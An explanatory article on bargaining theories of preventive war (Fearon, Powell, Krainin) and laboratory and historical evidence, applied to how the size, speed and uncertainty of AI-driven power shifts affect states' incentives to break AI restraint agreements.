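# How the speed, size and uncertainty of AI-driven power shifts shape incentives to defect

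## Why a deal made today can be undone by tomorrow's power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change which states are strong. It may also bring dangers that no state wants, such as systems that people can no longer control, so some governments and campaign groups want states to agree on limits. A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to limit or slow the development or use of advanced AI. Defection means breaking such an agreement, whether by stealth, open withdrawal or force.

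Whether such an agreement lasts depends partly on how its members expect their relative power to change. A state that expects to be much stronger in two years has less reason to honour terms that reflect its strength today. Its rival can anticipate this and has less reason to wait. Political scientists worked out this logic well before the current concern about AI, while trying to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have.

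### What two rivals can agree on

Suppose two states have to divide something worth 100. They can agree on a split, or each can give up 20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole. Each side's war value, which is what it can expect from fighting now after subtracting the 20, is therefore 30. Neither will settle for less than 30, but both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30 to a fight. In whole numbers, these splits run from 31–69 to 69–31, and together they form the bargaining range. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), uses this example to sharpen an old puzzle. If fighting uses up resources, a settlement that both sides prefer should always exist, yet wars recur.

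The result holds whatever the odds of winning. If everything at stake is worth 1, the first state's chance of winning is p, and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, then their war values are p − c₁ and 1 − p − c₂, which add up to 1 − (c₁ + c₂). The remainder, c₁ + c₂, is the cost of conflict (d), the share of everything at stake that a fight would destroy. In the example it is 0.4. As long as d is above zero, peace leaves something extra to share. *Rationalist Theories of War* (Slantchev, 2014) draws two consequences from this. A state that is certain to lose can still obtain something, because the winner would rather concede a little than bear the costs of fighting. And a status quo that one side finds intolerable does not by itself lead to war, because the other side will then prefer conceding to fighting.

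Fearon's result assumes that a true probability of victory exists, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states; and that the sides can divide what is at stake. The last assumption looks weak when the prize is hard to split, such as a throne, but Fearon points out that states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they don't reach a settlement inside the range. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One is private information combined with a reason to bluff. If each side in the example is sure it would win, each values war at 80, and no split of 100 satisfies both. Neither can trust the other to report its strength honestly, because a weak state gains by exaggerating and a strong one may lose the benefit of surprise by being frank. The other explanation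 is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later want to break it and nothing can stop them.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Now suppose the same two states divide 100 every year for five years. A war settles all the remaining years at once and costs each side a fifth of what is left to divide. At even odds, fighting in the first year is worth 150 to each state (half of 500, minus 100), while an even split every year is worth 250, so the bargaining range is wide.

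Both know, however, that after the first year one of them, the rising state, will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war instead of 50. From the second year on, fighting is worth less than nothing to the other, the declining state, because its expected winnings are a tenth of 400, or 40, and the war would cost it 80. It will then accept any terms, so the rising state can take everything. The most the rising state can hand over beforehand is the first year's entire 100, but the declining state can expect 150 from attacking at once. So it attacks, and each side ends up with an expected 150 when it could have had 250.

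A smaller rise, to 60 percent, would still have left room for a peaceful deal. The declining state could still count on 80 from the later years (40 percent of 400, minus 80), so any first-year share above 70 would make waiting better than war.

Fearon's own model runs over an unlimited number of periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chance of winning now and later, and let the discount factor (δ) be how much a benefit one period from now is worth today, where 1 means perfect patience. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, measured in multiples of one period's stakes. The declining state attacks when

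δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 leads to an attack unless fighting would make the declining state lose at least four periods' worth of everything at stake. In the five-year case, the same rise did not lead to an attack. Here the first period makes up only a tenth of the discounted total, so the rising state has less to offer before it grows stronger. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, later gave a more general condition comparing the size of the shift with the losses from conflict.

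In Fearon's view, preventive war arises from a commitment problem "rather than from differential power growth per se". In the first year of the five-year example, when the declining state has to choose, both sides still do better with the even split than with war. A court able to hold the rising state to that split would remove the danger without changing either side's odds of victory, but there is no such court above states. Without one, the declining state also cannot bind itself to fight later instead of giving in. If it could, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to attack now.

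In this account, both sides correctly agree on which is stronger now and which will be stronger later, and each knows that the other would like to avoid a war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion.

States have never had an enforcer above them, so the lack of one cannot explain why some power shifts end in war and most do not. Fearon grants this point. Without an enforcer, a deal can fail, but whether it does depends on things that vary, such as the size of the shift relative to the losses a war would bring.

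Fearon's historical evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but the promise would have had little value because Austria-Hungary could not have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But these motives made them more willing to risk war.

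In the model, a rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, or by transferring some of them, because this spares it an attack while it is still weak. An agreement to restrain AI would work the same way, by shrinking the power shift itself, which a promise to behave well afterwards could not do. But a promise not to build something must also be enforced, so the same problem arises at an earlier stage.

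Bargaining over a source of power is also risky because whatever one side gives up can weaken it in the next round of talks. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. The Finns refused in large part because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Concessions over computing power or access to AI models could create the same problem.

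### Takeoff and the three forms of defection

Two terms from the debate about AI describe how suddenly power might shift and by how much. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Some writers expect a fast takeoff and others a slow one. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one state to get its way over all others and keep that position. A state facing a rival with such an advantage would have a war value close to zero and no prospect of recovering it.

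A lead is how far the first AI developer or state is ahead of the second, measured in months or in capability. If both sides expect the lead to grow and to bring power with it, the leader is the rising state and the laggard is the declining one, even if their armies are evenly matched today. If they expect the laggard to catch up, the roles are reversed. Most people who write about AI races worry about a growing lead, which gives the two states different temptations.

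The leader may cheat by secretly continuing development while the other side holds back. It then keeps the benefits of the agreement until someone notices. How risky this is depends on the chance of discovery and how the rival would respond, and a hidden project probably also moves more slowly than an open one. Alternatively, the leader may withdraw openly in order to race. It then has nothing to hide, but the rival is warned and free to race too. How useful the warning is depends on breakout time, the time a state needs to go from what the agreement allows to a usable advantage. If breakout takes two years, the rival can respond in many ways, but if it takes two months, the rival may be able to do little except give in or strike.

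The laggard has less to gain from an open race that it expects to lose. It is tempted to take preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Such action ranges in severity from a covert operation that damages a data centre to a war. A laggard may also cheat if it believes that a secret project would close the gap.

Because some forms of defection harm the defector more than others, the same power shift can trigger one form and leave the others unattractive. For example, a laggard might expect to lose 25 out of 100 if the leader's project goes ahead. An open attack would prevent the whole loss but do the laggard 40 in damage, so the laggard would not attack. Sabotage would prevent two-fifths of the loss, or 10, and bring retaliation that does 5 in damage, for a net gain of 5. If the expected loss were 60, an open attack would be the better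 choice, with a net gain of 20 compared with 19 for sabotage.

The leader may also gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. Suppose it would gain 25 from a secret project that stays hidden and lose 60 if inspectors found it. If the chance of discovery is one in four, cheating is worth slightly more than honesty, but at one in two it is worth much less. Better inspection would then stop the cheating, but it would not stop a leader that prefers to leave the deal openly.

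Repeated interaction is the usual remedy for broken promises between states, because a state that cheats today loses cooperation tomorrow. Fearon explains when this fails, using the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate, so the threat of later punishment does not deter it. An AI lead that gave a decisive strategic advantage would put states in much the same position. Fearon is cautious about how often states have faced this problem. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks first-strike advantages more plausibly narrow the range of deals both sides would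 accept and make other causes of war worse.

### What states have agreed by December 2026

So far, the two leading AI powers have mostly promised each other to talk. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The closest thing to a restraint agreement concerns military use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping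 had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump had opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that this effort needs Washington and Beijing on board. In September, ministers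 and UN officials also called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). None of these understandings or proposals limits how capable an AI system a state may build, so states have little to defect from yet. The incentives to defect matter mainly for the stricter agreements that some people hope will follow.

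### Size, speed, durability and uncertainty

Forecasts of AI-driven power shifts often conflate four quantities that can vary independently. The size of a power shift (Δ) is the change in the rising state's chance of winning a conflict over a stated period, such as the 40 percentage points in the five-year example. Speed is how long that change takes. A 40-point rise is the same size whether it takes one year or five, but the slower rise gives the two sides more opportunities to adjust their bargain along the way.

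Durability is how long the resulting lead lasts. If the rising state's advantage in the example had disappeared after the second year, with the odds even again from the third, the declining state could have counted on 90 from the last three years. A generous first-year deal could have brought its total to as much as 190, so an attack worth 150 would no longer have been attractive.

Uncertainty concerns what the states know about the other three quantities. They may not know which of them will gain the lead, how much power it will bring, or whether the shift has already started. In Fearon's account, preventive war can happen without any of this uncertainty. Uncertainty may make a state hesitate to act on a shift that might never come, or it may lead both sides to expect victory, leaving no split that both would accept.

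## How large a power shift must be to break a deal

In the five-year example, a rise to 90 percent ruled out every peaceful deal but a rise to 60 percent did not, so the threshold lies between the two. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general way to find it.

His condition applies to coups and civil wars as well as invasions. It covers any case where two sides share a stream of benefits over time, cannot commit to how they will divide them in the future, and can each use some kind of force to secure part of the stream permanently while destroying some of it.

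### What the rising state can credibly offer

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. Let R₁ be the value of war to the rising state now, and R₂ the value of war to it one period later, when it is stronger. Let D₁ be the value of war to the declining state now.

To prevent an attack, the rising state has to offer its rival at least D₁. It can hand over everything in the current period, which is worth 1. Its promises about later periods are harder to believe. From the next period on there is again a stream worth B to divide, and the rising state will be able to get R₂ of it by fighting. Nobody will believe a promise to accept less than that. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state is therefore B − R₂, which is worth δ(B − R₂) today. Adding the two parts, the deal fails if

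D₁ > 1 + δ(B − R₂).

The current period's benefit plus the discounted value of everything later is simply the whole stream, so 1 + δB = B. Using this, and subtracting R₁ from both sides, turns the inequality into Powell's condition:

δR₂ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁).

A deal fails when the amount the rising state can take by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is what remains of the stream of benefits after each side has received its war value. A large shift may therefore stay under the threshold if it is spread over many periods.

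In a war whose winner takes whatever the fighting has not destroyed, R₁ is p(1 − d)B, R₂ is (p + Δ)(1 − d)B and D₁ is (1 − p)(1 − d)B. The surplus is then dB, the amount that a war would destroy, and the condition becomes

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

If both states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the starting odds drop out:

Δ > d/(1 − d).

A patient state hardly cares what it receives in the first period, because it is a tiny part of the total. The state compares what it would lose by fighting later instead of now, Δ(1 − d), with what it would lose from the fighting itself, d.

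### A worked case

Powell states his condition in symbols. The figures below come from applying it to invented cases. Powell did not produce these figures or the later calculations about sabotage.

Suppose that 100 a year is at stake indefinitely and that δ is 0.96, so the stream is worth 2,500 today. The rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the total value and leave 2,000 for the winner. Fighting now is therefore worth about 1,333 to the declining state and 667 to the rising state, and the surplus from avoiding war is 500.

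Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases to 0.7 next year and stays there. It could then get 1,400 by force, so it can credibly leave its rival at most 1,100 of the later stream, which is worth 1,056 today. Including this year's 100, the best credible peace is worth 1,156 to the declining state, less than the 1,333 it expects from attacking. It therefore attacks, and the two states together get 2,000 when they could have had 2,500.

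If the rising state's chance rises only to 0.5, it can get 1,000 by force. The best credible peace is then worth 1,540 to the declining state, and a deal can hold. The break-even chance is about 0.61, a rise of about 0.27. For very patient states, the threshold would be a slightly smaller rise of 0.25, because this year's 100 would count for less.

### Who keeps the surplus after the shift

The figure of 1,540 assumes an outcome generous to the declining state, in which the rising state, once stronger, settles for exactly what it could have won in a war and leaves the entire surplus to its rival. A stronger state may well demand more. If it takes the whole surplus, the declining state receives only its war value after the shift, which is 1,000 at even odds. Peace is then worth 1,060 today, and the declining state attacks after all. On this assumption, a rise of little more than 0.02 breaks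 the deal. If the two states split the later surplus evenly, the threshold is about 0.15.

In Fearon's formula, even a small rise in power could lead to an attack because the formula uses the harsher assumption. Powell argues more generally that a state with more bargaining power is better protected against an adverse shift.

His condition therefore gives the size of shift above which no deal can survive, but it doesn't guarantee peace below that size. In the worked case, whether a rise between 0.02 and 0.27 leads to an attack depends on how much the declining state can still extract once it is weaker. An AI laggard that controls something the leader needs, such as a step in the production of advanced chips, might keep a good part of the surplus even after the military odds have turned against it. A laggard with nothing to withhold would have reason to worry about much smaller shifts.

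### How the cost of conflict moves the threshold

For very patient states, the cost of conflict alone determines the threshold:

| Cost of conflict (d) | Rise in the chance of winning above which no deal survives |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

A state that starts with a one-in-three chance of winning can gain at most 67 percentage points, so no shift is large enough to rule out a deal once d, the share of the stakes that a conflict would destroy, passes 0.4. If a conflict would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough whatever the starting odds. Even a state that was certain to win would get only half by fighting, so it could credibly promise to leave its rival the other half.

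A nuclear war between the United States and China would almost certainly destroy more than half of whatever they were fighting over. By this arithmetic, expected AI progress should not lead either of them to start one deliberately. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which examines three scenarios for preventive military action, also rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms.

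The arithmetic assumes, however, that a conflict would be as destructive after the power shift as before it. A decisive strategic advantage might change that, for instance by letting the rising state disarm its rival with almost no losses. Suppose the rising state will be certain to win next year, in a conflict that destroys only 5 percent of what is at stake. It would then have no reason to leave its rival more than 5 percent. A patient declining state with a two-thirds chance of winning today would do better to start a war that destroyed 90 percent of what is at stake, since two-thirds of the remaining 10 percent is nearly 7 percent. The prospect of heavy losses today therefore prevents war only if the rising state also expects heavy losses of its own in a later conflict.

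Only one state can have a decisive strategic advantage, but Powell argues that an indivisible prize does not explain war by itself. Both sides would be better off agreeing to a lottery with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the losses of fighting. However, the loser of the lottery could refuse to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

The same arithmetic applies to the advantage of striking first. Powell shows that this advantage works like a power shift, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack. If a state's chance of winning is f higher when it strikes first and f lower when its rival does, the relevant shift is 2f. At d = 0.2 and otherwise even odds, patient states can't keep the peace if striking first raises either one's chance of winning above about 0.63.

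Powell also describes how peace can break down without any power shift. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state that eliminated its rival could spend that money on something else. Leaving aside any advantage from attacking, at least one of two very patient states will prefer war if war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two spend on deterring each other. President Eisenhower considered such a choice in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". A restraint agreement that reduced spending on an AI arms race would ease this pressure, but expensive safeguards against cheating would reduce the savings.

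### Why cheap sabotage is a different case

At a cost of 0.02, the threshold is a rise of only 2 percentage points. If a state could stop a rival's AI project by damaging a data centre, at little cost to either side, almost any expected shift in power would seem to justify the attack.

But the formula doesn't carry over to sabotage unchanged. In Powell's model, force secures a share of all future benefits, and the winner of a war never has to bargain with the loser again. Sabotage only delays a rival, because a state that loses a data centre still has its engineers and plans and can rebuild.

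The value of that time depends on the size of the shift. In the earlier example of a stream of 100 a year, suppose the two states divide it each year according to their odds of winning. The declining state receives 67 a year now and would receive 30 once the rising state's chance reached 0.7, so a year's delay is worth 37 to it. If a conflict destroys 2 percent of the stream's total value of 2,500, the loss is 50. If half of that loss falls on the declining state, it gains from sabotage that delays the shift by more than eight or nine months.

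When the expected rise is only 4 percentage points, delaying it by a year is worth 4 points, and the saboteur would need a delay of more than seven years to make up for its own losses. But if an attack with equally small losses for the attacker could have settled the contest permanently, a 4-point rise would have been enough to rule out a deal. Sabotage that does the saboteur little harm is therefore tempting when the expected shift is large, but much less so when it is small. Repeated sabotage may also become less effective as the rival learns to hide or protect its projects.

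The risk of escalation also raises the expected loss from sabotage. Suppose an attack would destroy 2 percent of what is at stake if it stayed limited, but had a one in ten chance of leading to a nuclear war that destroyed 90 percent. The expected loss would be about 11 percent. Even for an attack that settled the contest, the threshold would rise from 0.02 to 0.12.

Sabotage can sometimes prevent a larger conflict by making the shift smaller. In the worked case, a rise to 0.7 ruled out any deal, but sabotage that held the rise to 0.6 would bring it just below the threshold. *Hassling* (Schram, 2021) models a declining state that can use limited force to weaken a rising one. In the model, when the rise would otherwise rule out a peaceful bargain, such "hassling" can avert a preventive war and spare both states some of its losses. One of the paper's cases is Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian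 nuclear reactor, in which Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and then bombed the site.

*Hassling as Money Burning* offers a different reason why low-level conflict might prevent a war. If the harassment would continue after a war, winning would be worth less, so the declining state has less to gain from attacking. In Powell's terms, its war value falls, and the rising state can satisfy it with a smaller offer.

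Being good at sabotage can also backfire. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) shows this for a case in which the rising state doesn't know exactly how its rival will respond. If the rival is good at limited strikes, the rising state may expect a strike rather than a war and so take bigger risks. The rival may also become easier to read, which makes it harder for the rival to bluff about going to war. Schram applies this to Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors. Saddam Hussein may have concluded that further defiance would bring more bombing of this kind, but it helped bring about the invasion of 2003. This is a conjecture about Saddam's thinking, but it would explain why he took a risk that looks reckless in hindsight.

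For AI, the best-known proposal of this type is "mutually assured AI malfunction", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a proposal in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. Such sabotage could count as defection under a restraint agreement, but here the threat of it is supposed to enforce restraint. How well the threat works depends on how long an attack would delay the leader. A state that expected a two-month delay might go ahead anyway, whereas a two-year delay could make the attempt pointless.

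### Laboratory tests

There are few clean historical tests of Powell's condition because nobody can rerun a rivalry with a smaller power shift, but experimenters can rerun a game with one. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs of students in Nanjing divide 10 tokens and then another 10. At each stage, the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight. A fight at either stage ended the game and cancelled any earlier division. Each player then paid 5 tokens, and a lottery gave all 20 to one of them.

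In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting immediately was worth 11 tokens on average to that player (80 percent of 20, minus 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so purely self-interested players should always have fought. In another version, the declining player started with a 70 percent chance. Fighting immediately was then worth 9 tokens on average, so a first offer of 9 or 10 should have prevented a fight.

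The researchers also varied the cost of fighting and whether the rising player's promise about the second stage was binding. They ran one further version in which players could chat before each round and another in which the same pairs stayed together throughout. Each of the 470 students played 20 rounds of a single version.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Share of first stages that ended in a fight |
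|---|---|---|
| Basic version | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player starts at 70 percent | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | War | 71.8% |
| Players chat first | War | 28.9% |
| Same pairs throughout | War | 37.4% |

The differences go in the predicted direction, but the threshold is far from sharp. Lowering the declining player's starting strength from 80 to 70 percent should have cut the rate of fighting from 100 percent to zero, but it cut the rate by only about 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining fights followed low offers. Among declining players who received the maximum first offer of 10 tokens, 46.8 percent still fought in the basic version, compared with 25.1 percent when they started at 70 percent. This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the shift's size,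 because the shift shrank from 50 to 40 points only by making the declining player weaker at the start, which itself makes fighting less attractive.

The cost of fighting had a larger effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens, only 7.8 percent of declining players who received the maximum offer fought, and fights almost disappeared in the later rounds. When it cost 1 token, 65.2 percent fought even after the maximum offer. However, the researchers chose two costs that were far apart to produce a bigger contrast.

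Binding promises helped less than the theory implies, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42.2 percent of cases, their promises totaled less than the necessary 11 tokens, and declining players fought in 59.8 percent of those cases. Declining players also fought in 31.8 percent of the cases where the total was high enough.

Without binding promises, the rising players made the low second offers that the declining players had reason to fear, averaging less than half a token in the basic version. Letting them announce a second-stage plan in advance had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought, but free conversation cut the rate of fighting by about half. Many of the pairs that talked settled on an equal split, either through two offers of 5 tokens or through one offer of 10 followed by nothing.

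Some declining players may have accepted 10 tokens because they preferred a sure thing to a gamble with a slightly higher average. The students earned about $10 on average, so they had far less to lose than a government deciding whether to attack. The game also gave the rising player all the bargaining power, so it tests the harsher version of the theory, in which the declining side keeps none of the later surplus. Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011), which varied how much the future mattered and found more preventive wars when it mattered more, as Powell's condition implies.

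### Evidence from actual wars

The main difficulty in applying the theory to real states is that it concerns the power leaders expect a rival to have, while most data record the power it already has. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) builds a statistical model of future power and uses its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. It finds that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely the other state in the pair is to start a war against it.

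This supports the claim that expected shifts make attacks more likely. It is weaker evidence for Powell's threshold, which also depends on how much the states would lose by fighting, and it relies on leaders' expectations having roughly matched the model's forecasts. The theory also predicts responses other than war. Levy, a political scientist who has studied preventive war since the 1980s, describes preventive war as one of many strategies that follow a "better-now-than-later logic". A declining state that chose sabotage because it would lose too much in a war would be acting on the same logic, but a count of wars would not include it.

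## Whether the same shift is safer when it is slow

Powell's condition implies that almost any rise in power would be safe if spread over enough years, because each yearly step would be small.

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows that this conclusion is too optimistic. A deal can fail because of the total loss the declining state expects over the coming years, even if no single year's loss would justify a war.

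### Adding up the whole path

Suppose the rising state tries to keep the peace by handing over everything for t periods, not just one. From then on it can get R₁₊ₜ by fighting, so it can credibly leave its rival no more than B − R₁₊ₜ. Today, the t periods of full benefits are worth B − δᵗB and the later share is worth δᵗ(B − R₁₊ₜ). Together they come to B − δᵗR₁₊ₜ. If this is less than D₁, the declining state's war value now, no peaceful offer is good enough. Rearranged in the same way as Powell's inequality, the condition is that for some number of periods t,

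δᵗR₁₊ₜ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁).

Under Krainin's condition, a deal fails if the amount the rising state can take by force at some future date, discounted to today, exceeds what it can take now by more than the bargaining surplus. Powell's condition is the special case in which that date is the next period (t = 1). Krainin's condition therefore covers every case that Powell's does, as well as those in which the shift becomes large enough only at a later date.

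For a war whose winner takes whatever is left, the only change to the earlier formula is that δᵗ replaces δ:

(1 − d)[δᵗ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

Krainin's example uses the same values as the earlier worked case (p = 1/3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.96 a year). Peace breaks down if the rising state's chance of winning grows by 82 percent in one year, to about 0.61. It also breaks down if that chance grows by about 9 percent a year for twelve years, but not if it grows by a total of 85 percent over ten years.

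With 100 a year at stake, attacking at once is again worth 1,333 to the declining state. In the twelve-year case, the rising state's chance of winning ends up at about 95 percent. If the rising state hands over all 100 every year until then, those payments are worth 968 today. After that, it can get 1,904 by force from a stream worth 2,500, which leaves 596 for the declining state, worth 365 today. The best credible peace is therefore worth 1,333, the same as attacking, and if the rising state grew slightly faster, peace would be worth less than attacking.

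The problem shows up only when the years are added together. After discounting, the first year's growth adds 32 to what the rising state can take by force, and the twelfth year's adds 53. Both are far below the surplus of 500 from avoiding war, but all twelve years together add 500, which equals the surplus.

The 85 percent rise brings the rising state's chance of winning a war to about 0.62. If this happens within a year, the best peace is worth 1,316 to the declining state, slightly less than an attack. If it takes ten years, the declining state can receive, in today's value, 838 before the rise is complete and 842 afterwards, for a total of 1,680, which is well above what it would get by fighting.

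### What the extra years are worth

In the example, the rising state's final chance of winning has to exceed 0.333 × 1.75/0.96ᵗ to rule out a deal, where t is the number of years the shift takes. The middle column below gives the results, and the other two give them for more and less patient states.

| Time the shift takes | δ = 0.99 a year | δ = 0.96 a year | δ = 0.90 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
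| 1 year | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2 years | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 10 years | 0.65 | 0.88 | No rise is enough |
| 13 years | 0.66 | 0.99 | No rise is enough |
| 20 years | 0.71 | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

At 0.96, a shift that takes fourteen years or more cannot rule out a deal at the start, because even certain victory would come too late to matter enough. (It might still do so later, once the steepest part of the rise is close.)

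In this model, a slower shift is safer because the declining state gets years of benefits first and discounts the losses that follow. This protection disappears as states become perfectly patient, because δᵗ approaches 1 as δ does, and the earlier limit of 25 percentage points then applies whether the rise takes one year or thirty.

These figures assume that the rising state hands over everything while it grows and leaves its rival the whole surplus afterwards. Speed matters more if the rising state keeps the surplus, because it then has to compensate its rival for each year's decline out of that year's 100. The low limit found earlier for this case, about 2.4 percentage points, applies only to the first year's growth. An even rise from 33 to 62 percent would therefore lead to an attack if it took ten years, but not if it took twelve.

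Borrowing could give states in a fast shift some of the benefit they would get from more time. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang let the rising state sell bonds against its future benefits. In one of their illustrations, the rising state could secure about nine years' worth of the stakes by fighting after the shift. Borrowing against that would let it offer far more than the current year's resources. Borrowing prevents some wars in their model, although larger, faster and more persistent shifts still make war more likely.

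Lenders hold back, however, when the rise may not happen, because a state that fails to grow may be unable to repay. Of two shifts with the same expected size, the less likely but more extreme one is therefore more dangerous. Krainin and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapons programme. An AI project with a small chance of producing a decisive strategic advantage would be another. Krainin and colleagues also assume that the borrower repays whenever it can, which is doubtful for a state that no longer has to fear anyone.

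### Historical rates and the length of a period

A rise of 82 percent in one year is far larger than any annual shift Powell found between the great powers, the largest of which was 6.8 percent. If only year-to-year shifts could cause preventive wars, it would be hard to explain a great-power war as preventive unless the states expected fighting to do very little damage.

Krainin's condition makes the explanation more plausible. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by 6.8 percent a year, the deal in the example would survive. But if a war destroyed a tenth of what was at stake instead of a fifth, twelve years of such growth would rule out a deal. Growth in a single year would have to reach 39 percent to rule one out. The comparison is rough because historical data measure states' capabilities, not their chances of winning. Still, it shows how the bargaining theory can account for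 the slow changes that power transition theory emphasises. That older school studies how rising challengers overtake dominant states, and Krainin presents the result partly as a link between the two theories.

Whether a shift in power exceeds the limit in Powell's condition can depend on how long a period is assumed to be, even if nothing about the two states changes. This matters for AI because forecasts of its progress often deal in months. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is expected to climb steadily from 33 to 70 percent over twelve months. Treated as one yearly step, this 37-point rise exceeds the limit of 27 percentage points. Treated as twelve monthly steps of about 3 points each, it stays far below the monthly limit of 25.

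Krainin's condition avoids this problem by adding the steps back together. A yearly discount factor of 0.96 corresponds to a monthly one of about 0.997, and applying the monthly factor for twelve months gives the same threshold as applying the yearly factor once. States that bargain every month discount the next round very little, so the size of each monthly step is weak evidence of whether a deal can last.

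For AI, the first rows of the table matter most. With δ at 0.96, moving from a one-month shift to a two-year shift raises the threshold by only about 5 percentage points. An AI lead that would change the odds of a conflict by 40 points would break the deal in the example at either speed. Two years might give the declining state time to catch up or find new defences, which would help by making the shift smaller, but the delay itself would help very little. A ten-year delay would help more.

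### How patient leaders are

The protection that a slow shift provides depends on states' discount factor, which nobody has measured well. This is the weight a state gives next year's payoffs relative to this year's. Krainin and colleagues call 0.95 a year reasonable, and Krainin's own example uses 0.96. These values are in line with ordinary interest rates, but they are assumptions about governments. The declining state's patience matters most, because that state has to decide whether to fight now or accept worse terms later.

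A leader may care less about the future than such rates imply. One who has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year, and places no value on what happens afterwards, has a δ of about 0.77 once the usual discount is included. In the example, this leader would never attack over a shift that took three years or longer, but would attack over a one-year shift if it raised the rival's chance of winning above 0.76. Such a leader could ignore a rival's decade of economic growth and still strike at an AI project expected to succeed within months. The difference between slow and fast shifts is therefore greatest when leaders are short-sighted.

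The political scientist David Edelstein makes a related argument about rising powers in general. Albert Wolf's review for the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, describes the book's claim that declining and rising powers cooperate more often than theories of preventive war suggest. In Edelstein's account, leaders who discount the future heavily tend to overlook long-term power shifts and take the gains available now. His cases include Germany's rise under Bismarck and the transition from British to American leadership. Wolf finds the argument convincing but objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without such a measure, it is hard to rule out that historians inferred the short horizons from the cooperation they are supposed to explain.

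Experimenters can avoid the measurement problem by setting the discount factor themselves. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had students play a version of Fearon's model in which the rising player's chance of winning a fight went from 30 to 70 percent after the first round. After every round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 30 percent in some sessions and 70 percent in others, and the higher chance made the future more valuable. The theory predicted that this would make cooperation harder, although a higher chance of meeting again is usually expected to help people cooperate.

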